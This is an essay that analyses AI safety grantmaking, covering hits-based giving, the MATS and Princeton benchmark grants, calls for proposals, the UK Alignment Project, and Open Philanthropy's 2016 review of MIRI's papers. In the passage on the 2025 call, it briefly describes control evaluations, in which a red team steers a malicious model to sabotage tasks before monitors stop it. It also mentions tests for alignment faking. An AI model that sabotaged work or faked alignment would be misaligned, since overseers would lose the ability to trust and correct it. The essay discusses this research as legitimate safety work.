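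Karnofsky's argument for going against experts is that an idea with good evidence and expert approval has probably found funders already, so another donor adds little. He expects the largest gains to come from important ideas that most people have not yet accepted, which by definition look doubtful when a funder considers them. His examples include Katharine McCormick, who by one biographer's account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He believes the controversy kept governments and other funders away. Philanthropists can take such bets because they need neither a profit nor wide approval.

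He thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder, but when experts disagree with each other, as they do in AI safety, the funder should learn enough to take a side. He also let friends advise him and apply for money, even though he shared a house with some of them, because excluding them would lose him ideas from the people whose judgment he valued most. As safeguards, he proposed disclosing the connections, looking for the best counterarguments and consulting staff who had no ties to the applicants.

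A funder who takes this approach does not require strong evidence, expert consensus or distance from the applicants, and so gives up much of what would normally stop a bad grant. Karnofsky accepted that overconfidence was a real risk. To distinguish his approach from arrogance, he asked funders to admit their doubts, study the case against their own ideas and keep to ordinary ethics. A funder could meet all of these standards of conduct and still choose bad grants for years.

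### Can hits-based giving excuse any failure?

If a funder expects nine grants in ten to fail, one failure doesn't show that it chose badly, but a long run of failures can, provided the funder has said how often it expects to succeed. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 12%, and the chance of 50 in a row is about 0.5%. If the chance of success is 1%, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 61%. A funder that never stated a rate can therefore explain away a long run of failures by claiming that it expected 1% of its grants to succeed, rather than 10%.

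The size of the hits matters as much as their number. *Hits or misses based giving* disputes the premise that three or four successes in 100 make up for the rest. If the grants are equal in size and the failures achieve nothing, four successes have to average 25 times the bar for the whole portfolio to meet it. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, another critic offered $1,500 for a study that would count the hits.

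*Most donors get risk wrong* advises donors to leave most risky giving to funds that make enough grants to survive a high failure rate. A donor who makes three independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 73% chance of seeing all three fail.

Even with a complete list of AI safety grants, people would disagree about which ones were hits. Coefficient Giving has tightened its rules in a way that partly addresses this problem. According to *Hits-Based Giving*, its updated version of Karnofsky's 2016 essay, it does not fund a project if staff are unsure what success would look like, and staff attach forecasts to their grants. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant over one with a higher estimated expected value. The 2016 essay does not adjust for this optimism.

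### What the MATS grant proves

Berger singles out one success in AI safety, the 2019 grant of $250,000 to what became MATS. He writes that the students behind it were connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. He reports that MATS now has a few dozen full-time staff, including his wife, and that its alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes.

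The funder's own records suggest a less direct path. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists a $250,000 award in December 2019, which is very likely the grant Berger means, since the year, amount and university match. The award's description, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, is about two professors who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" and wanted to expand student research and a speaker series, and it does not mention a summer programme for engineers. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1.5 million over two years for the Stanford initiative. Further support came in November 2021, and then just over $1 million for the second MATS cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*.

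If that is the right grant, a theory of change based on its stated purpose would have had better-informed students as its final outcome. The grant is good evidence for giving flexible money early to capable people in a neglected field. It is much weaker evidence that grantmakers can identify the most successful grants beforehand, because the plan did not include the result that made this one famous. MATS also cost more than $250,000, since it needed several larger grants to reach its present size.

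A single success also cannot show whether the strategy is a good use of money. Suppose MATS came from one of 20 speculative grants of $250,000 each, costing $5 million in total, and the other grants achieved nothing. If it had instead come from one of 200 such grants, costing $50 million, and the rest had achieved nothing, Berger could tell the same story about MATS, but the return per dollar would be ten times lower.

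Karnofsky raised this problem, *survivorship bias*, in a footnote about his historical examples. He argued that he had not picked them from a huge number of possibilities, because the philanthropists were already among the few prominent ones interested in their issues. But each of those philanthropists could still have paid for many projects that failed.

Coefficient Giving names some disappointments in its updated essay, but none is an AI safety grant: work on gene drives against malaria has not yet saved lives, most of the pandemic funding its grantees campaigned for never came through, and some science projects stalled. Its staff probably know much more than they publish. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they describe a decade of watching what their AI grants did or didn't achieve, helped by private information about grantees. Outsiders know about the successes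 but not the total number of speculative grants, so they can't use MATS to estimate how likely the next one is to succeed.

### When a grant might do harm

Hits-based giving assumes that a failed grant achieves nothing. A grant with sign uncertainty may instead make things worse, and Muehlhauser gives an example in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If it instead has a 40% chance of +100, a 40% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of −100, the expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it may no longer be cost-effective enough to fund.

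If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero. It would also be zero if the chance of harm stayed at 20% but the harm were twice as large as the benefit. Spreading money over many grants doesn't help here, because the harms add up along with the successes.

Muehlhauser met this problem more often in AI governance than in technical work. He asked about regulation, and also whether speeding up AI development in general would be good, because growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or bad, because there would be less time to prepare. His organisation therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, training, advice to governments and the few aims it had come to believe were good. Such grants can still do harm, for instance if the AI researchers they train go on to build more powerful systems.

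### The Princeton benchmark

In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, to measure how well AI agents do software engineering. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* names Karthik Narasimhan as the project's leader. The critical post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* pointed out that Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents. A second grant, of $547,452, went to Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, who had co-founded a company developing a software engineering agent. The post argued that money meant for safety was going to people making AI more capable.

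Open Philanthropy had foreseen the objection. The grants came from a request for proposals that distributed $25 million in all. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that some experts expected AI agents to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect, and that existing tests could not settle the matter. It argued that harder, more realistic tests might narrow this disagreement, give policymakers firmer evidence for safety rules and provide warning before agents became dangerous. It conceded that such tests might also speed up dangerous AI, but judged the benefits larger. It excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, although grantees could make incidental improvements to an agent in order to test it.

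Ajeya Cotra, who ran the call, was blunter about the downside. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reproduces an email in which she told colleagues in the field that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She was worried about the *unilateralist's curse*, which is the tendency, when any of several people can launch a project alone, for the one who most overestimates its value to go ahead. So she asked 47 people with experience in AI safety whether the call would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

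The survey is good evidence that she was not acting against the field's wishes, but weaker evidence that the call was beneficial, because the respondents had no more data on acceleration than she did and at least two of them worked at Open Philanthropy. Respondents also had to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers could not show that the grants cleared the bar. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "Positive" but put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%. Nate Soares, who had no idea whether the call was positive, feared that the tests would give false reassurance and saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed danger. Oliver Habryka leaned positive as long as the money paid for small training runs, but thought a $5 million run to train advanced agents would be bad.

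Under the critical post, a commenter named Owen assessed the grant in much the same way as the formula. He thought that without this benchmark developers would probably find another to aim at, so the grant would add little acceleration, but that it was more likely to make a difference by showing the public what AI could do. The argument is reasonable, but the same reasoning may apply to the benefit, since forecasters can use another benchmark too. Owen was still mildly sceptical of the grant, because he suspected that most projects of this kind turn out underwhelming and the price seemed high to him, though normal for an academic grant. He added that a grantmaker who had seen a good prototype might rightly disagree.

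Some of the benchmarks from the call proved useful. Open Philanthropy reports in its 2025 follow-up, *Request for Proposals*, that the British and American AI safety institutes tested new models before release with two of them, LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking. In the 2025 call, the funder also prefers tests of specific dangerous abilities, and ranks tests of cyberattack skills above tests of general coding, because a high score should be direct evidence of a catastrophic risk. A software engineering benchmark like Princeton's would have been a weaker candidate under those rules.

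## Calling for proposals, and how the call changes what applicants offer

Open Philanthropy published its preferences, which influenced the benchmarks researchers offered to build as well as the ones it paid for. A grantmaker can choose only among the projects that reach her. Some answer a public call, some are projects she persuaded someone to start, and others come from contacts whose judgment she trusts. How she finds projects affects which good ones she never sees and which weak ones take up her time.

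### Public calls, active grantmaking and referrals

A funder can use a public call to reach people it has never heard of. But *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) argues that applying takes three different skills, because the applicant has to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it and offer to run it. A researcher who sees a gap but is too busy to fill it will not apply, and neither will a good manager who doesn't know what the field needs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, therefore accepts ideas from people who don't want to carry them out. It pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal, and helps find someone to lead the project.

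Coefficient Giving's governance team faced the same limit. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff wrote that many critical gaps had drawn no good applications. The projects they wanted included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. They closed their public call to spend more time recruiting founders.

A call also attracts applicants who already have plans that nearly fit. A laboratory can spend an afternoon adding a paragraph about catastrophic risk to the proposal for a project it has already planned, and it loses only that time if the funder rejects the application.

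With active grantmaking, the funder doesn't have to wait for the right applicant. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), by a member of Coefficient Giving's technical team, describes a request from Jason Gross for $10,000 of computing time. Mendel urged him to plan something bigger and, after several conversations, gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to start an organisation for formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. Their company, Theorem, later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort of start-ups.

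The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant, which is decent evidence that Mendel changed their plans. The valuation is weaker evidence that the grant was good for safety, because investors were estimating future profits.

Active grantmaking misses people the grantmaker has never met, and it can also produce weak projects. A grantmaker who thinks of an idea, chooses the founder and then writes the recommendation is judging her own work, and a founder who needs the money has little reason to tell her that the idea is bad. Coefficient Giving's chief executive warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which the funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors.

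Referrals are quicker because the recommender has often watched the applicant work. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people have contacts or special knowledge that let them notice a few good opportunities. But a capable newcomer who knows nobody in the network will get no referral, and a likeable person with a mediocre project may get several. Those referrals can look independent even if everyone who made them heard about the project from the same friend.

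### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It has also used public calls. In 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it helped pay for projects that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had selected through one. In February 2025 it opened a much larger call for technical AI safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough.

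Open Philanthropy gave applicants a list of 21 research areas. It marked eight that it was especially eager to fund, including tests of whether a model pretends to be aligned during training. It marked three others for which it would set a high bar: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Staff said they had favoured areas their evaluators already knew, and that the list did not rank areas by importance. They also expected to fund some research outside the list.

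Each area then had its own eligibility criteria, which Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* sets out along with features that staff would like but did not require. The two invented researchers with the sabotage monitor would have fallen under *control evaluations*, a starred area. These test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were trying to get round them. A proposal needed three things:

- tasks that resemble valuable real work but give a malicious model a chance to do harm;
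- a "blue team" that designs a way of getting the tasks done without being sabotaged;
- a "red team" that controls the malicious model and tries to cause the harm before the blue team shuts it down.

Some criteria kept out work that is easy to produce and teaches little. Work on *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, had to show a model competently pursuing a harmful goal rather than just making a mistake, because staff expected incompetent failures to disappear as models improved. Anyone proposing a more transparent design had to build a working language model eventually, and could not claim success just by translating one of its components into ordinary language.

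Applicants to Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety proposals first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. People could send as many as they liked, even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Other funders use a short first stage to benefit applicants. According to *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation hoped that two stages would save applicants time, although it did not expect to be able to give feedback to those rejected at the first stage.

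Open Philanthropy told some applicants to "revise and resubmit". The call closed on 15 April, but staff kept the form open for these applicants until 15 July. A second proposal can be better because the applicants have changed the experiment, or only because they have learned which words the funder likes. A grantmaker can compare the two versions to check whether the researchers would now do anything different.

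Successful applicants then submitted a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For small grants, staff expected to need only the proposal and a short video call. Larger grants required more discussion, and staff hoped to decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Overheads could not exceed 10% of direct costs, far less than many American universities charge, but staff offered to structure some grants as gifts to get round the problem.

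Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants send the full proposal within six weeks of the invitation but set no strict deadline. It warned that its bar for funding would rise through August and September as staff moved to other work. A proposal that would have been funded in June could therefore be rejected in September.

### What the call produced

Coefficient Giving reports that it made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024, and that the call contributed to the increase. The totals cover all the team's technical grants, including any made outside the call. The organisation's account doesn't include the number of applicants, so outsiders can't work out an acceptance rate.

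Mendel writes that the team tripled its staff, roughly tripled its grants, and thinks the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the extra money funded excellent projects as well as marginal ones. But this is the team's own estimate, in a post recruiting new staff.

The growth had causes besides the call. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says that by early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so the field lacked money and people rather than useful lines of research. Some of the projects might have reached the funder anyway. A fairer measure of the call's effect would be the number of grantees who had no earlier contact with the staff and would not otherwise have done the work.

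### The UK Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about its selection. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed all of them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. It shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million.

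| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800+ | – | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | under 13% | under 13% |
| Grants | 60 | 59% | under 7.5% |

Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, which about seven in eight applications did not pass. A good project that passed it had better than even odds of funding. AISI's earlier call for research on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI risks was about as selective. *Strengthening AI resilience* reports 20 awards from over 300 applications, or less than 7%.

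A fund's acceptance rate depends on who applies as well as on how strictly it judges applications. The Long-Term Future Fund's rate of 37.4% was about five times the Alignment Project's, but that does not mean its judgment was five times less strict. In the Alignment Project's call, the UK government invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject as well as specialists, and an invitation like that will bring in more applications that don't fit.

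The invitation also drew unusual projects. One grant went to a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are applying that work to AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training a model easier to predict. A funder that relied on referrals from alignment researchers might well have missed both groups.

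AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their theory of change, plan and budget before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This help reduces the advantage of people who are already good at writing applications, at least among the 101 on the shortlist. It also makes the written proposal a poorer guide to the applicants' own judgment, because the best argument in it may have come from AISI. Reviewers who want to assess that judgment will have to question the applicants directly.

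In February 2026, AISI announced that the next round would open in the summer. The UK government now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Anyone who spent the spring fitting a project to the five criteria has had to look for another funder.

### How applicants respond to criteria

Some applicants respond by changing how they describe their work. The invented pair already speak of monitors and sabotage, so they could meet the requirements for a control evaluation with almost no rewriting. A computer-security laboratory might have spent years on similar experiments under another name. Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its guide that some security research uses similar methods, but a screener reading only 300 words can easily recognise the pair's project and overlook the laboratory's, unless someone at the laboratory has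 learned the field's vocabulary.

Other applicants change the work itself. Suppose a theorist sends two expressions of interest, one on the question she cares about most, with a 10% chance of a grant, and one on a starred topic, with a 30% chance. If the two decisions are independent, there is a 27% chance that only the starred project is funded and a 7% chance that only her own is. A call can therefore move researchers like her onto the funder's topic even if they don't think it is more important.

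A call can also influence people who never apply. A commenter on Mendel's post uses the list of research areas to help people entering the field think about which experiments they would like to run. Redirecting researchers is much of the purpose of a call, and it does a lot of good if the funder has chosen the right topics. After a bad choice, though, many people make the same mistake at once, and their similar proposals can look like independent agreement that the topic matters.

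The funder's own staff can introduce such mistakes. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises placements with the team, says that writing one section of a call usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outsiders. Those steps help, but the staff still choose which outsiders to consult and which areas to mark with a star.

A grantmaker can find out how much her criteria change what applicants propose by asking what they would work on if the money weren't tied to a topic. If many name a different project, she can ask them to make the case for it. This takes a few minutes per interview, and she may hear about work that nobody thought worth submitting.

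### Does the largest funder shut out the field's founders?

These effects matter more when one funder is much larger than the rest. In 2024 the head of a nonprofit that had lost Open Philanthropy's support argued that hardly anyone who had created or shaped AI safety could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. In his view, the funder had come to prefer people who would not embarrass it or say strange things in public. He thought it never stated these conditions, and that grantees learned them by watching their funding shrink. He admitted that much of this was speculation and named a few people who might be exceptions.

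Another commenter replied that many early researchers no longer need grants, because they work for AI companies or governments. That explains why some founders are missing from the list of grantees, but it doesn't show that the funder would support them if they applied. The critic answered that the incentives inside AI companies are even worse.

In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving says it expects many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff, who also disagree with each other. It adds that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grants will probably improve an applicant's odds. Someone who rejects the funder's assumptions may still win a grant, but she has to use part of a short application to explain why she rejects them, while other applicants can use all of it to describe their project.

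The rejected applications would provide good evidence on this. If unconventional applicants did worse than conventional ones with equally good records, the critic would have a strong case. The funder could make that comparison itself, although judging which records are equally good would again depend on somebody's view of the field.

### Does the technical portfolio rest on a doubtful plan?

Other critics object to the research Open Philanthropy funds. They believe its strategy is to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe enough to do the remaining alignment research. They argue that the methods it funds will stop working once systems become much more capable than people. Researchers would then need to know what to ask their AI assistants and how to recognise a good answer, and the critics say this takes mathematical and philosophical work that Open Philanthropy neglects. Because it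 is such a large funder, other donors may assume that somebody is already paying for this work. One critic thinks the neglect is so serious that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants may do more harm than good.

Open Philanthropy accepts much of this. In the 2025 call, its staff wrote that many techniques for early systems would probably fail on far more capable ones, and they were far from confident that any existing method would keep working. They asked for fundamental research on the problem and included theoretical areas in their list. They starred one of these areas, which was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing.

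But two of the three areas with daggers were conceptual work and new approaches to superintelligence, which are close to what the critics want. Open Philanthropy said its staff thought that conceptual work had attracted more interest than its chances of progress justified, and that new approaches had failed to make clear progress. Staff also said they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones, and advised applicants who had a choice to pick another area. For new approaches, they would consider planning grants of three or six months, so that someone with a promising idea could develop it before asking for more money.

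Such caution is reasonable for a funder that doubts its own judgment in an area, but it leaves staff with fewer proposals to learn from. Before the call, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at the organisation, wrote that staff had looked for opportunities they were missing and been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He also said that a shortage of grantmakers had held their work back. The results of the search are some evidence against there being dozens of strong projects waiting for money. They are weaker evidence about theory, because staff who struggle to recognise good theoretical projects would find few of them even if many existed.

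The funder's experience suggests that grantmakers' expertise makes a large difference. In a comment on Mendel's post, another grantmaker there says the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in theory and interpretability without Mendel, who used to work on mathematical theory. In the same discussion, a critic who had spoken to the organisation three times concluded that it was able to fund the work he favoured, but that most of its grantmakers did not understand the technical ideas behind it. He thought they seldom learned such ideas because most people who explain them to grantmakers are also asking for money. He suggested hiring one person who understood the work deeply, and sent the organisation about ten names.

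Hiring from that list would test his claim at little cost. The new grantmaker could run a small call in the areas marked with daggers, and colleagues could see whether she found projects they had missed. She might share the critics' blind spots, so the funder would still need a sceptic to question her choices.

### Do researchers underfund advocacy?

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group counted about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. He also checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, and concluded that essentially none had made grants at a traditional foundation. One had spent a decade in a senior development role, probably fundraising, and a few others had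 worked for ordinary charities.

He linked this to a shortage of advocates in the field. He estimated that three people research American AI policy for every one who campaigns for it. Good policy ideas then go unused because nobody drafts them as laws or presses legislators to pass them. He suspected that grantmakers with research backgrounds are more comfortable with research proposals, and that some are friendly with the people who write them.

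The similar ratios fit his explanation, but they would also appear if grantmakers and grantees came from the same pool of people. A count of backgrounds also doesn't show how anyone voted. Several of the funders had turned down his group, which gave him direct experience of their decisions and a reason to think them wrong. A better test would be to give the same advocacy proposals to grantmakers with research backgrounds and grantmakers with political backgrounds, and see whether the two groups rated them differently.

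Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for rejecting his group. Gifts to organisations that lobby heavily get less favourable tax treatment in the United States and are more sensitive for donors, so money for them is scarce. Staff also doubted the group's political skill and its lobbying record. The tax rules would limit a grantmaker of any background, but people who have never lobbied could easily misjudge someone else's skill at it.

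Donors also impose their own limits. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Critics said the exclusion covered almost anything right of centre, but a staff member said that it was much narrower and that other donors had funded such work. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its governance call that Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists might fund a strong proposal.

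The staff member added that millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre projects, but that years of searching had turned up few good ones. One critic replied that the staff rarely meet the people who could run such projects. A shortage of applications is consistent with both explanations, because people who expect a refusal may never apply. If the funder published what some donors refuse to fund and how much money is still available from others, those people would at least know whether a proposal was worth writing.

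## Reviewing the quality of technical research

A funder may employ nobody who can judge the research in a technical proposal. Open Philanthropy faced this problem with MIRI in 2016. It published many of the reviews of MIRI's research along with its reasoning, and MIRI published its forecasts of what the reviewers would think, so outsiders can follow the case almost from start to finish.

At the time, MIRI spent about $2 million a year, mainly on a programme called *Agent Foundations*. Its researchers wanted a mathematical account of good reasoning, because they doubted that people could make a very capable AI system safe without understanding how it reasoned. The work often fell outside any academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it.

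### Twelve reviewers and a hundred hours of study

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that are fixed but would take too long to work out. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. In standard probability theory, the chance that it is a 7 is either zero or one, but a sensible reasoner would say about one in ten. MIRI was looking for consistent rules for assigning such probabilities. The fifth result was about computer systems that reason about systems like themselves.

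Open Philanthropy asked for the selection to favour work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. This also helped to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have collaborated on.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers, and two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all from outside the organisation. According to an email reproduced in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, the outside reviewers would judge the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. The advisers would judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more papers like them would reduce the risk from AI.

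No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, called *logical induction*. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and a programme officer. The officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, including many conversations with its staff. Then the grantmakers and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

### A strong paper that might not matter

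Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought all five results were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. A program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe has to trust proofs made by something very like itself, but Gödel's theorems show that a rich, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for reasoning about programs that check programs that check programs, to any chosen depth, though each extra level requires stronger assumptions. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's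 Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

The two advisers who read the paper were less excited. One thought it about as promising as other AI safety research, and the other thought it less promising because he expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Neither found fault with it, but both said they were poorly qualified to judge its technical merit.

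The outside reviewers of another paper, about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, disagreed about how difficult and original its mathematics was. One wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's own proof. The first reviewer knew of no other paper on unlimited delays, but the second cited a 2013 theorem that already covered them under certain conditions.

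A funder that had hired only one of these two would have got a misleading answer about the paper's novelty. But people can resolve such disagreements by looking up the theorem and checking the proof. MIRI posted clarifications of the disputed steps.

Disagreements about relevance were harder to resolve. One adviser objected that the paper "Inductive Coherence" only guaranteed what a system would do eventually, given enough time to think. A system could meet that standard and still be certain today of something it had not proved. He preferred research like the recent fix for a flaw in a popular training algorithm, which had made AI systems systematically overoptimistic. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that this was good research, but expected other machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He thought he and the adviser disagreed mostly about how hard it is to make advanced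 AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

Expert review can usually establish whether a technical result is correct, new and difficult. An expert can also explain what the result would be good for, but judging its relevance to AI safety ultimately depends on a forecast about AI. A computer science professor can't make that forecast by reading the paper more carefully, and skill in mathematics is only a modest qualification for making it.

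Open Philanthropy used its forms to ask each adviser how the work was most likely to prove relevant, and how it was most likely to prove irrelevant. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if *deep learning*, the method behind today's AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. A grantmaker can combine that answer with her own forecast. Suppose she thinks some research would be worth twice the funding bar if transformative AI came from something other than deep learning, and nothing otherwise. If she gives that future a 30% chance, the research is worth 0.6 times the bar to her. Her colleagues can apply their own forecasts to the same review.

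### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant had nothing to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were, and the advisers and grantmakers generally agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI had also helped other researchers get started, and its unusual pessimism might lead it to notice ways standard methods could fail. Open Philanthropy also wanted to pay for some of the considerable time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

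Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, possibly because he understood it better. Even if the sceptics were wrong, few traditional funders would support MIRI. But Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off the whole subject.

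Staff felt they could make a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signalled their attitude. The technical review therefore had a large effect on whether MIRI got $3 million or $500,000, but much less effect on whether it got anything. A funder planning a similar review could ask beforehand which decision the review might change. If the grant will be small and based mainly on an organisation's other achievements, twelve reviewers are probably too many.

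### MIRI's forecast of its own reviews

A grantmaker asked Soares to predict the reviews before they came in. He gave probabilities for "good", "meh" and "bad", and warned that he hadn't thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers: good / meh / bad | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Predictions with long delays | 8% / 57% / 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical, and one found gaps in the proof |
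| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% / 65% / 25% | The one outside reviewer was very positive |

MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a poor review would give almost no evidence of how much progress it had made.

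Suppose a reviewer has an 8% chance of liking a paper that contains real progress and a 2% chance of liking one that doesn't. The first figure is close to Soares's forecast for the paper on delays, and the second is invented. A grantmaker who starts out 50% confident that a paper contains real progress should move to about 48% after an unimpressed review, but to 80% after an enthusiastic one. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that reviewers would rarely like real progress. He thought that the techniques people eventually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think he could have come up with them himself.

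Open Philanthropy recorded the warning but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. The warning is hard to assess because a group doing weak research could make the same prediction and be right. One critic of MIRI argued that weak research explained the verdict better than a failure to communicate did. The critic said MIRI could hardly have had a fairer hearing, since the officer and Christiano had both worked with it before.

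The reviews give some reason to side with the critic. The outside reader of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper understood and praised it, although Soares had put the chance of a good review at 10%. The officer later observed that reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews if prejudice or confusion had been to blame.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and said the criticisms were reasonable, although some disagreements would take longer conversations to resolve. It defended the papers on delays and inductive coherence as steps towards a better result, logical induction. One paper described how to respect logical connections between claims, and the other how to learn from patterns in which claims turn out true. The obvious methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and trying to combine them had led to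 logical induction. Reviewers judging how hard each paper had been to write could easily miss this.

Part of the failure was ordinary misunderstanding. Midway through, the officer summarised what he had learned, and MIRI's director discovered that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across quite differently. The director concluded that he should have asked for a summary much earlier. A grantmaker can check for such misunderstandings with little effort by explaining the research back to the applicants before sending it out for review.

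### One enthusiastic reader

By the arithmetic above, one enthusiastic reviewer can count for more than several indifferent ones. In 2017, Open Philanthropy found such a reviewer, an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, who wrote very positively about logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual amount it had declined to give in 2016.

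Most of the advisers still held the opposite view, and Open Philanthropy said it remained sceptical of the research. It had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which can be enough to justify a grant under hits-based giving. It added that it wouldn't normally make such a grant because of one review, and that it had by then made several other AI grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

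The weight given to the review should depend on how many qualified people had a chance to write one, and Open Philanthropy did not give that number. If ten of them read a weak result, and each has a 10% chance of loving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. A funder can guard against this by choosing its reviewers in advance and recording all their answers, including "I didn't find it interesting enough to finish".

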